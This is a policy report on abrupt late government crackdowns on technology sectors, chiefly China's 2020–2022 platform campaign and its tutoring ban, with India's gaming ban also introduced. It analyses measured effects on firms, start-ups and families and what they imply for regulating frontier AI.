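# Abrupt late crackdowns on technology sectors and what they imply for governing frontier AI

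## What counts as a late, abrupt crackdown, and how its effects are measured

Governments often leave a new technology sector largely alone while it grows, then act against it suddenly once it is large. China did this to its internet platforms starting in 2020, after companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had expanded for some twenty years with little interference. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline. Such interventions raise practical questions about whether the harm decreases, who obeys, where the money and the activity go, and what is left of the industry. The answers bear on how governments should treat the most capable AI systems, which have also developed under light regulation.

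### Late, abrupt and strict

A crackdown is a burst of state enforcement or prohibition much stricter than what the sector had faced before, so an inspection that a bank would find routine can be a crackdown for an app company. It is late if the sector already has large firms, many users and investors who depend on it. It is abrupt if the notice period, the time between a rule's announcement and its enforcement, is too short for firms to adjust.

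Lateness and abruptness do not always occur together. Australia's age limit for social media was late but not abrupt, since Parliament passed it about a year before it took effect. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses a US moratorium that was abrupt but early. It halted funding for experiments that make lethal influenza viruses more transmissible, which stopped work in a few laboratories before any industry had grown up around it. A legislature can also write a strict rule early and attach a trigger, a condition set in advance that brings the rule into force when met. Such a rule may take effect late without surprising anyone.

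If a company fails after a ban, the ban's abruptness is to blame only if more warning, such as a year's notice, would have saved the company. The ban might have caused the failure however much warning the company had.

### Why governments act late

The standard account of the problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered its design and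 use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the dependence on oil. Today the harms are plain, but changing cars means also changing the many things that depend on them.

Collingridge called this growing interdependence "entrenchment". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list features from his work that make a technology hard to redirect: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. By these criteria, a nuclear plant is far more rigid than a tutoring company that rents classrooms. Politics adds another kind of rigidity, because people with a stake in a technology's survival will defend it.

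*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. He put little faith in better forecasting and instead advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, while accepting that this flexibility costs money. Croy objects that nobody can judge how much to spend on flexibility without some forecast of the mistakes. In 1908 it was as impossible to estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution as to foresee the pollution. Croy also thinks that most technologies lie between ignorance and rigidity. He doubts, for instance, that the electric car of 1990 was a new technology in the way the car of 1908 was, since analysts could forecast its consequences far more accurately.

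The historical record supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes decades in which regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up. They acted late, but they knew the pollutants and had tools to deal with them. Regulators knew less about how nuclear accidents might unfold, but strict control was feasible because the danger was concentrated in a small number of facilities run by technically competent organisations. Those facilities are a chokepoint, meaning a small set of firms or assets through which an activity must pass, so that a rule applied there reaches the whole activity.

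The same article puts AI in a harder group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these names covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at the name will cover too much or too little. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a related worry, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his book on AI governance. He doubts the value of banning AI techniques, since they have both good and bad uses or do not correspond neatly to particular harms, and would have regulators look at capabilities instead.

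A crackdown is an awkward case for Collingridge, who argued that a technology is slow and expensive to control once it is entrenched. A state with enough power can shut down an entrenched industry in a week, but this may only shift the cost of the change to workers, customers or investors, or to another country.

### Why they then act all at once

The dilemma explains delay better than haste. Political scientists explain haste with the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute both patterns to scarce attention. A government cannot debate everything at once, so it leaves most issues to small communities of specialists. When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, and it usually depends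 on a favorable public image. American nuclear power had a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and expertise, and began to lose it when opponents portrayed the technology as dangerous.

Once an issue reaches the president and Congress, new people get involved, most of whom want change, and fairly small events can have large effects. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime increased together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

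Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, express this statistically. If officials followed many indicators of a problem, gave each a sensible weight and adjusted policy in proportion, year-to-year changes in policy would follow a bell curve, because sums of many separate influences tend to do so. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this with five indicators and 10,000 random draws. They measured the results by kurtosis, which is roughly the degree to which a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.0. Equal weights produced 2.94, and putting 80% of the weight on one indicator raised it to 5.65. Changes in US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 have the same peaked shape, with many tiny adjustments and a few enormous ones.

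In their reading, officials focus on one aspect of a problem, let errors build up in the rest, and rush to respond when they can no longer ignore them. For example, American policymakers had plenty of information pointing to trouble at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse became public. If this is right, the severity of a crackdown reflects years of neglected problems as well as the scandal or accident that set it off, and may be out of proportion to either.

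Chinese budgets suggest that authoritarian states adjust less smoothly than democracies, even though few people can block their decisions. *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism* examines spending by 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012, using L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that extreme values distort less. A bell curve scores 0.123, the maximum is 1, and higher scores indicate more abrupt change. The Chinese regions averaged 0.87, compared with 0.37 for the United Kingdom's national budget and 0.54 for that of the United States. The proposed explanation is that leaders get bad information because junior officials hide failures and the state suppresses critics. Leaders therefore learn of problems late and meet no opposition when they overreact. Regions with more labour disputes, a signal leaders do watch, had steadier budgets,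 though the correlation was modest (−0.276).

In *Punctuated equilibrium through autocracy and democracy*, Sebok and Berki also found evidence in 155 years of Hungarian budgets that democracies have an informational advantage. Budgets are only indirect evidence about crackdowns, however, since a ministry can ban an industry without spending much. The legal scholar Angela Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as swinging from laxity to harshness.

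Public concern also changes over time. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that it follows a cycle, in which people discover a problem with alarm, realise what progress would cost, and gradually lose interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested this idea on US government organisations and found that they were most active during the peak of concern or immediately after it. But the institutions that governments build in such periods often outlast them, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out. A study done three months after a crackdown may therefore measure enforcement at its peak and reach different results from one done after three years.

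### What to measure

Six outcomes matter in every case. One is the stated aim, meaning the harm the government said it wanted to reduce. Another, narrower outcome is formal compliance, which means doing what the rule says, whether or not that harm falls. If a government limits gaming hours so that children sleep more, a games company can comply fully by logging every child out at the required hour, even if the children then watch videos until midnight and sleep no more than before.

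Activity can survive a ban through evasion, where it continues secretly or in disguise within the jurisdiction, or through displacement, where it moves to another place, firm or product. A bitcoin miner who hides machines in a warehouse is evading a ban, while one who ships them abroad has displaced the mining. Whether displacement counts as failure depends on the government's aim. If the machines leave, the ban has succeeded in freeing up domestic electricity but may not have lowered global emissions.

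Capital flight is the withdrawal of investment from a sector or country because of the intervention. It can affect firms that the rule doesn't cover, if their investors conclude that those firms will be targeted next. The last outcome is industry structure, which means the number and size of firms and how easily new ones enter. Strict rules can entrench the biggest companies, which can best afford lawyers and compliance staff, but a severe enough ban may destroy the biggest companies first.

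Governments usually count closures and registrations well, but they count evasion poorly because the people doing it hide from officials.

### Two ways of estimating an effect

A simple comparison of before and after will mislead if other things changed in the meantime. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Imagine a law that limits gaming by under-18s. Before the law they play 10 hours a week, and afterwards 7. People aged 18 to 20, whom the law does not cover, go from 12 hours to 11. The estimated effect is

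(7 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −2 hours.

A before-and-after comparison would have given −3, but something else, perhaps a dull season for new games, took an hour off everyone.

The method assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the law. The method also assumes that the law does not affect the comparison group, which crackdowns can violate. If teenagers borrow their older brothers' accounts, for example, recorded teenage play falls and recorded adult play rises, and both errors make the law look more effective than it was.

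An event study estimates the effect of news from a share price's departure from its expected path. Suppose a company's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day a ministry announces a ban, the market falls 1%, so the expected fall in the shares is 1.2%. They actually fall 9.2%. The difference, which economists call the abnormal return, is

−9.2% − (−1.2%) = −8%.

If the company was worth $50 billion the day before, the news cost its shareholders $4 billion.

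That figure captures only the surprise. If rumours had circulated for a month, some of the loss came earlier and a one-day window misses it, so event studies suit abrupt rules better than rules with long notice. The figure also reflects investors' expectations about profits rather than whether the public gained, so ending a lucrative but harmful business should produce a large fall in share prices.

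### The cases, and frontier AI

This report compares seven sets of interventions: China's campaign against its internet platforms; the bans on private tutoring in China and real-money games in India; China's ban on bitcoin mining; age limits on online games in China and social media in Australia; New York City's short-term rental law; the nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima accident; and the US order against Anthropic's models. In each case, the rules were sudden or severe, they affected a large sector, and somebody measured the outcomes. The instruments range from bans to time limits and registration, and the governments range from the Chinese party-state to an American city council.

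Every case chosen this way is a sector in which the state intervened, so the set cannot show how often governments left a large industry alone and nothing bad happened. The set also favours places with good data. The cases are better evidence on how kinds of intervention differ than on whether to intervene at all.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot close behind. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters, so nobody can withdraw access afterwards. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) attributes the difficulty of regulating frontier systems to their rapid spread and changing abilities, particularly where malicious users could cause large-scale harm. *An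 Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also describes a pacing problem, in which legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technical change. Many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Since June 2026, people debating whether to intervene have had an actual shutdown to consider.

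## China's campaign against its internet platforms, 2020–2022

Before 2020, China's official approach to its internet companies was "tolerant and prudent" regulation, which the legal scholar Liyang Hou equates with almost no regulation. The leadership wanted companies that could rival America's, and regulators also had a legal reason not to intervene. The big platforms commonly raised money abroad through variable interest entities, offshore companies that collect the profits of Chinese firms in which foreigners may not buy stakes. The legality of this structure was unclear, and officials feared that reviewing a merger between such firms would look like approval of the structure. Alibaba and Tencent could therefore buy other companies for more than a decade with little scrutiny, as Angela Zhang points out in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*.

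The campaign began in autumn 2020 and lasted about 18 months. Regulators used competition, data, labour and financial rules, many of them hastily written, against most of the largest platforms.

### From Ant to Didi

The first target was Ant Group, a financial company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ant ran the payment service Alipay and lent to consumers, using money from state-owned banks and taking little of the risk itself. China's central bank had seen two private financial groups fail, Anbang and Tomorrow, and feared having to rescue a third. It began tightening the rules for financial technology in 2018 and wanted Ant to hold more capital. Ant meanwhile hurried to sell shares to the public, as Zhang told The Wire China in April 2024. It dropped "Financial" from its name in July 2020, and its prospectus presented it as a technology company because investors pay more for technology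 companies than for lenders. Just before the listing, Ant was valued at $320 billion, more than JPMorgan.

In October Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, and the authorities then stopped the listing at the last minute. The speech may have determined the timing, but the central bank had already issued draft rules that summer on the risks of online finance.

In December 2020 the leadership made "preventing disordered capital expansion" a policy priority. On 24 December the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, announced that it was investigating Alibaba. On 7 February 2021 the government issued antitrust guidelines that restricted platforms' exclusive deals, discriminatory pricing, promotion of their own products and acquisitions of other firms.

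The Alibaba case concerned forced exclusivity, or making merchants "pick one of two" platforms. A merchant who sold on both Alibaba's sites and a rival's, such as JD.com, could lose its place in promotions and rank lower in search results. SAMR presented its findings to Alibaba on 6 April 2021. According to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, the company waived its right to defend itself or ask for a hearing. On 10 April, SAMR fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, according to the translated decision in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*.

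That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York against the advice of Chinese regulators. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, opened a security review, and it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had announced that it would leave the New York exchange. Unlike Ant, which the state had stopped before the public owned any of its shares, Didi already had new public investors, and they bore much of the loss.

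The campaign went well beyond these companies. In July the government banned for-profit school tutoring, and in October SAMR fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for forcing merchants into exclusive deals. By March 2022 the big technology companies had lost $2 trillion in market value since their peak in early 2021, according to Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024).

The campaign ended abruptly that spring, although the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, dates the wider change of policy to late 2022. In October 2021 SAMR had proposed much broader rules, similar to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which might have covered about 30 platforms. Three years later it had not acted on them. Hou counts 107 SAMR decisions on platforms by the end of 2024, 102 of them about mergers that companies had failed to report. The fines totaled just over 22 billion yuan, and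 Alibaba and Meituan owed nearly all of it.

### Zhang's dynamic pyramid

In *High Wire*, Zhang explains the campaign with her dynamic pyramid model. The pyramid has four tiers, according to Yan's (2025) review of the book. The Party's top leaders form the first tier, and their legitimacy depends on economic growth, political stability and nationalism, which can conflict. Below them are the regulators, then the technology companies, and at the bottom the consumers and small businesses that use the platforms and have the least influence.

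Regulators answer to the leaders above them rather than to the public, so they watch closely for what those leaders want. While the leaders wanted growth, officials risked contradicting national policy if they punished Alibaba and risked little if they ignored JD.com's complaints. The companies encouraged this leniency. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature, and platforms took investment from state-owned funds and relatives of senior politicians, who then had reason to protect them. Leaders were slow to learn of problems, which by 2020 included unfair competition, data leaks and traffic accidents involving delivery riders with impossible deadlines.

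When the leaders changed their minds, everyone below them did too. Officials now had to demonstrate loyalty, and agencies raced each other to claim new powers. The agencies faced few checks. Zhang told the HKU Bulletin (2022) that the lack of a transparent process under judicial oversight creates a risk of over-enforcement. Chinese companies are also unusually cooperative with regulators who pursue them, as Alibaba was when it gave up its defence. Eventually the damage to investment alarmed the leaders, who relaxed the pressure, so new problems could start to build.

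Zhang calls the system hierarchical, volatile and fragile. It is fragile in that markets stay nervous even after the pressure eases. In December 2023, for example, a draft rule on video games caused a sell-off, although earlier drafts had circulated among lawyers and the agency mainly wanted a year-end accomplishment to report.

The model resembles Jones and Baumgartner's account of American policy, in which officials neglect a problem and then overcorrect, but Zhang puts more weight on officials' careers and less on their limited attention. The model fits Alibaba better than Ant, because the central bank did not wait for a signal and had been trying to restrain Ant for two years before the leadership backed the effort.

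The model is also better at explaining how the campaign unfolded than why China's leaders started it. Some critics attribute the campaign to Party politics before the 2022 congress, and the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette suggest it gave officials a chance to prove themselves. Supporters see it as an overdue response to monopoly and inequality. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically and economically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so the leaders may have thought they could risk a crackdown.

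### Start-ups in the platforms' shadow

*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, a study in *Management Science*, found that start-ups did worse after February 2021 in the industries where the big platforms were most active. Rong, Sokol and colleagues report in their summary of the study, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, that monthly investments in these industries fell by 22.66% and the entry of new firms by 17.37%, relative to other industries. Start-ups should have done better in these industries if restraining dominant firms makes room for newcomers.

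The study uses difference-in-differences to compare industries exposed to six companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DiDi, Meituan and JD.com) with industries that were not. An industry counted as exposed if one of the six had its core business or a subsidiary there, or had invested in one of the industry's large firms. For example, online music was exposed because of Tencent's QQ Music, and fitness because Tencent had invested in the exercise app Keep. This gave 41 exposed industries and 127 others.

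*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, an earlier version of the study by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, covers 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments in the year before the guidelines and the year after. It leaves out investments by the six platforms because the guidelines restricted those directly. Its monthly averages per industry show where the difference came from.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
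|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

For investments, the simple difference-in-differences is

−0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69 a month.

About four-fifths of this gap comes from growth in the other industries. The fall in the exposed industries was small enough to be chance, and the total number of investments across all 168 industries rose by about a quarter. The published figure of 22.66% therefore means that the exposed industries missed a boom, not that more than a fifth of their investors left. The entry of new firms fell more sharply, by half in the exposed industries and by a third elsewhere, though some of both declines may only be due to databases being slow to add young companies.

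The guidelines probably also affected the comparison group. When an investor backs a medical company instead of a shopping app, the exposed group loses an investment and the comparison group gains one, so the estimate exaggerates the loss to the economy. Rong and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding 16 industries that the state favoured under its Made in China 2025 plan. Including those industries barely changed the results.

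The study also found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before February 2021. In 500 repetitions that each treated 41 randomly chosen industries as exposed, the average effect was close to zero. These tests make a fluke unlikely, but they cannot rule out another shock that hit the same consumer internet businesses in the same months. One such shock was the tutoring ban. Excluding six education industries barely changed the estimate for investment and shrank the estimate for new firms by about a fifth. It is harder to exclude the effect of the pressure on Didi, which made American listings look risky for other consumer internet companies. The halt to Ant's listing and the Alibaba investigation came before February 2021. If they had already frightened investors, the baseline was already depressed and the study understates the damage. The results are safest to read as an estimate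 for the campaign as a whole, of which the guidelines were a part.

Early-stage funding shrank the most. Rong and colleagues attribute this to investors' uncertainty about which business models regulators would still tolerate once a start-up had grown. New companies in the exposed industries also became less similar to the big platforms, perhaps because their founders were avoiding attention.

A second explanation for the decline is that start-ups lost their most likely buyers. Many venture investors make their money when a larger company buys the start-up, and the platforms had been keen buyers. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance closed its strategic investment department a month later. Clear rules announced a year ahead would still have hurt start-ups if they drove away these buyers. The study's results cannot show how much of the decline longer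 notice would have prevented.

### Why Alibaba's shares rose when the fine came

In *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on China's Digital Platforms*, Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) used event studies to add up Alibaba's abnormal returns over several days around each announcement in its antitrust case. Their summary, *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, reports that after SAMR announced the investigation in December 2020, the abnormal fall in Alibaba's shares was 8.6% to 18.2% in Hong Kong and 8.3% to 13.9% in New York, depending on the days and method used. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value*, by Huang, Yin and colleagues, covers Chinese and American platforms from 2010 to 2022 and likewise finds that the opening of an investigation in China significantly lowers the company's value.

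When SAMR announced the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history, against Alibaba, the company's shares rose by as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong and 9.2% in New York. In Europe and America, fines usually push share prices down. Investors had allowed for outcomes much worse than a fine. Khoo and colleagues attribute the rise to the vagueness of Chinese law, which left unclear which sales SAMR would count, what would increase or reduce the penalty, and whether it would also confiscate profits.

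Suppose, for example, that investors think a case is equally likely to end in a $3 billion fine or in restrictions that cost the company $60 billion. They lower their valuation of the company by the average, $31.5 billion. If the regulator then imposes the fine and closes the case, the company's value rises by $28.5 billion on the day the fine is announced.

The rise in April shows that the result was milder than investors had expected. It does not prove that uncertainty is harmful in itself, since a harsher decision would presumably have caused a second fall. Clearer rules on penalties might still have reduced shareholders' losses in December, even if the fine had been the same. Uncertainty harms the economy mainly by leading people to put off decisions, such as whether to fund a start-up, and share prices reflect this only indirectly.

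Hou, by contrast, concludes that share gains in the days after the fines, about 6% for Alibaba and 8% for Meituan, cancelled out the deterrent. But this leaves out the fall in Alibaba's shares when the investigation opened in December. In Hong Kong, even the smallest estimate of that fall is larger than the largest estimate of the rise in April, so Alibaba's shareholders still ended up worse off.

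Khoo and colleagues calculate that the fine was 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements, which implies a loss of roughly $66 billion. Over the whole investigation, the fine was 1.8% of the loss, which implies a loss of about $154 billion. Comparable figures are 16% in the European Union and 13% in the United States. The larger estimate is less reliable because many other things happened to Chinese technology companies between December and April. Alibaba's shares underperformed by 17% to 25% over that period, but shares of JD.com, a rival that Alibaba's exclusivity had harmed, also underperformed by 17% to 20%. Much of the $154 billion probably reflects the wider campaign or other bad news for the sector.

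To estimate the effect on profitability, Khoo and colleagues built a "synthetic Alibaba", a weighted combination of similar companies that shows how Alibaba might have done without the case. They put the cost at "7% to 9% in gross profit margins", which could mean percentage points or a proportion of the margin. A company with a 40% margin would end up at 31% to 33% if it lost 7 to 9 points, but at about 36% to 37% if it lost 7% to 9% of its margin.

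### Merchants, market shares and chips

SAMR's case against Alibaba seems to have achieved its aim of ending forced exclusivity. SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop the practice and to report on its compliance annually for three years. Merchants could then sell on several platforms without punishment. The fall in Alibaba's margins, whatever its exact size, is what one would expect if the company had lost some power over its sellers.

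It is less clear that the campaign made the industry more competitive. Baum and Bryson (2024), in *Policy lessons from China*, used data on 1,142 listed companies from 2019 to 2022 and concluded that the new competition rules had reduced concentration and growth in the main markets of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. They measured concentration by companies' stock market value because they thought official figures were unreliable. By this measure, a market becomes less concentrated whenever the leader's shares fall further than everyone else's, even if customers buy as much from the leader as before.

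Alibaba began losing customers to a competitor long before the campaign. Its share of online retail sales fell from 76% in 2015 to 61% in 2019, as Pinduoduo, a discount shopping platform founded in 2015, grew. Pinduoduo overtook it in active users in March 2021, before SAMR had finished its case. Hou cites this as evidence that Alibaba was not dominant, and criticizes SAMR for spending only about three months on the case and never showing that exclusivity had shut rivals out. Even if the figures are right, Pinduoduo might have grown faster without exclusivity. Zhang argued in 2024 that the competitive landscape had hardly changed. Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share, while new data laws raised costs for all firms and burdened small ones most.

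Venture capital investment in China also rose to a record $130.6 billion in 2021, from $86.7 billion the year before, which complicates the picture of a chilled economy. The figures come from the research firm Preqin and were reported in The Japan Times. Investors joked about "PPT companies", which had nothing to show but a PowerPoint presentation. Chinese semiconductor start-ups raised $8.8 billion, more than six times as much as American ones, and biotechnology companies raised $14.1 billion.

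This fits the study of start-ups, in which investment outside the exposed industries rose. Money mostly moved within China, from consumer internet companies to fields that the government favoured, and Rong and colleagues also found little sign that investors had moved their money abroad. The shift was a success for the leadership, which wanted less shopping and gaming and more chips. Whether it was good for the economy depends on what the new companies achieved, and enthusiasm for the favoured fields did not guarantee results. Tsinghua Unigroup, once China's semiconductor champion, collapsed in 2021 after years of state support.

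### The slump that followed

The boom in venture investment did not last. MacroPolo's *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024) examined more than 5,600 investments by China's 40 leading private venture capital firms between 2020 and 2023. In 2022 and 2023 the firms made 46% fewer deals than before, worth 54% less in total. A growing share of the money went to manufacturing and other physical technologies, while investment in education, financial technology and gaming almost stopped.

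Only part of this can be attributed to the crackdown, because other events also gave investors reason to hold back, both in the industries it targeted and in others. China's zero-COVID policy kept cities under threat of lockdown until the end of 2022, and economic growth fell to 3.1% that year. Property investment dropped by 10% as the developer Evergrande defaulted, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The $2 trillion fall in market value up to March 2022 also cannot be attributed entirely to the crackdown, because it is measured from a peak and reflects all the bad news of the following year.

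The shift among industries is better evidence of the crackdown's effect than the overall decline, since a weak economy alone would not explain why gaming and financial technology suffered so much more than manufacturing. But American policy also pushed investors towards chips. That move gathered pace in 2018, two years before Ant's planned listing, when the American government cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American technology.

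These events are less likely to have distorted the studies by Rong and colleagues and by Khoo and colleagues. The data on start-ups end in January 2022, before the economy slowed sharply, and the method removes the effect of any shock that hit all industries equally. The share-price movements were measured over only a few days, so a property slump is unlikely to have affected them much. Both studies are therefore more convincing about the first year of the campaign than about its lasting effects.

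### Enforcement and the big firms up to 2026

By 2026 regulators were again imposing large penalties on the same companies, although Zhang had predicted in 2024 that the memory of the crackdown would make them reluctant to act. *Seven Platforms Fined over 3.5 Billion* (Ma Xiaohua, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year SAMR penalised seven shopping and delivery platforms, including Pinduoduo, Meituan, JD.com and several Alibaba services, a total of 3.6 billion yuan for tolerating "ghost" takeaways, online food outlets without genuine premises. SAMR also penalised the platforms' legal representatives and food safety directors personally.

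In July SAMR ordered the travel company Trip.com to pay 5.2 billion yuan. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) reports that Trip.com had forced some hotels into exclusive agreements and made them offer it the lowest price online. Five years after the Alibaba fine, another dominant platform was still forcing exclusivity, so the fine had not deterred the practice across the sector. The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) reports that in September SAMR's Beijing branch opened investigations into four more travel-booking businesses, including units of Meituan and Alibaba.

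The two sets of penalties total 8.8 billion yuan, equal to about 40% of all antitrust fines on platforms up to the end of 2024, though the takeaway cases concerned food safety rather than monopoly. Procedure has become somewhat more predictable. The Trip.com investigation took about six months, compared with less than four for Alibaba, and SAMR gave the public a month to comment on its June 2026 draft rules on food delivery subsidies (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*). SAMR now describes its approach as routine supervision, a phrase also used in Caixin's *China Tightens Antitrust Oversight of Online Platforms* (2025).

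This renewed activity doesn't fit well with the Carnegie Endowment's idea that China relaxes when its economy is weak, since consumer spending was sluggish in 2026. One reason may be that officials now see the platforms' price wars as part of the economic problem. They call this "involution", meaning competition so fierce that businesses cut prices below cost and quality suffers. Strict enforcement can then seem helpful to the economy, whereas in 2022 it seemed like a threat.

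The large platforms survived the campaign, and Alibaba has become one of China's main investors in AI. In the quarter to September 2026, its revenue rose by 10% to 271.5 billion yuan and its AI cloud revenue by 53%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. *Cloud Profits Double, Ten Billion for Qwen* (Rao Fuying, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending in those three months was 50.5 billion yuan, nearly three times its 2021 fine. In August it had raised another HK$80 billion for AI by selling new shares, which suggests that investors no longer shun the company. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. He attributed this to changes in government policies around the world that affect computing power, including new export controls.

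## Overnight bans on private tutoring in China and real-money games in India

China's big internet platforms came out of the 2020–2022 campaign with their main businesses intact, but its tutoring companies did not. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of younger pupils in school subjects. Four years later India's parliament banned online games played for money, another industry with large companies and foreign investors. The two bans were similarly sudden, but Indian companies could ask independent courts to overturn theirs, and immediately did.

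### What China banned

Chinese governments had been trying to lighten pupils' workloads since 1988, without much success. PKU BiMBA's *Double-Reduction Policy Yet to Work Magic* (2023) describes research by Zhou, Lei and Shen, which found that the policies of 2005 to 2018 did not clearly reduce workloads or spending and widened the gap in what families invested in education. Those policies were often too vague for officials to monitor.

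The new policy was much more specific. The Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 24 July 2021. It is known as "double reduction" because it was meant to reduce both homework and tutoring. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sets out its terms. Schools could give no homework in grades 1 and 2, at most an hour a day in grades 3 to 6, and at most 90 minutes a day in grades 7 to 9. Companies that taught school subjects to children in those nine grades had to become non-profits, and the government stopped licensing new tutoring companies. The companies could not take foreign capital, sell shares on a stock market or advertise. They could not teach at weekends, in holidays or late in the evening, and could charge for at most three months in advance. Arts and sports classes were exempt, as was most tutoring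 for the last three years of school.

The government wanted lighter workloads, lower costs for families and, in the long run, less inequality.

Estimates of the tutoring industry's size vary widely. Ding, Lei and colleagues, in *When the Load Lightens*, put it at $120 billion in 2020, or 0.8% of China's GDP. Liu and colleagues give $100 billion for 2019 in one place and $200–300 billion in another, citing Deloitte both times. The industry employed more than 10 million people, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dreams die young for China's private tutors as jobs vanish*.

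The government gave almost no notice, and shares in the leading companies fell by about 60% when the news came. But one tutor told the newspaper that her employer had expected a change of policy and dismissed many of its staff in May. Companies had a few months to wind down. TAL Education, one of the two largest, stopped teaching school subjects to grades 1 to 9 at the end of December.

### Lost jobs and closed companies

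*Biting the hand that teaches* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses online job advertisements and company registrations to measure the damage from China's tutoring ban. Within four months, tutoring companies posted 89% fewer jobs, half as many new companies registered, and three times as many closed. These changes could include effects of the pandemic. To isolate the ban's effect, Huang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare cities with many school-age children, which had more tutoring to lose, with cities that had fewer. For every 10,000 extra children, a city lost another 50 education job postings a month, or 2.2%.

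Scaled up to the whole country, this comes to 3 million lost job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in lost value-added tax over 18 months. The journal abstract calls the 3 million "job losses", but the same researchers' summary, *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, calls them job openings, which is what the data measure. The number of people who lost their jobs could be lower, because a company that freezes hiring loses all its openings even if it keeps its staff, or higher, because a company that dismisses thousands of teachers may have had few openings to lose.

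Arts and sports schools also shrank, even though the policy encouraged children to take their classes. Including them roughly doubles the estimated effect on the sector. Huang and colleagues attribute the schools' decline partly to shared ownership, since many entrepreneurs ran both these and academic tutoring schools, and the failure of one hurt the other. With a year's notice, an owner might have been able to separate a piano school from a mathematics business, although the mathematics business would still have become illegal.

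According to official figures, the number of registered tutoring institutions fell by 83.8% in the first school term and by more than 90% within a year. But when Liu and colleagues counted tutoring centres on Gaode, a popular Chinese map app, they found little decline. The app may have been slow to remove centres that had closed, or centres may have given up their registration and kept operating, perhaps under the name of an art school.

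### What families did instead

The studies of households appear to contradict each other. Ding and colleagues used a national survey that follows the same families to compare pupils in grades 1 to 9 with older pupils, whom the policy barely affected. In the first year, the younger group's tutoring fell by an hour a week relative to the older group's, their weekday study time fell by 12 minutes, and their families spent less. The share of pupils with at least mild symptoms of depression fell by 2.2 percentage points, from around 15%. Children from poorer families improved the most.

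This is the best evidence that the policy achieved one of its aims. It does not show that the tutoring ban was responsible, because schools cut homework at the same time. The only round of interviews after the policy began was in 2022, when many cities were under lockdown. The comparison removes the effect of lockdowns only if they affected younger and older pupils alike.

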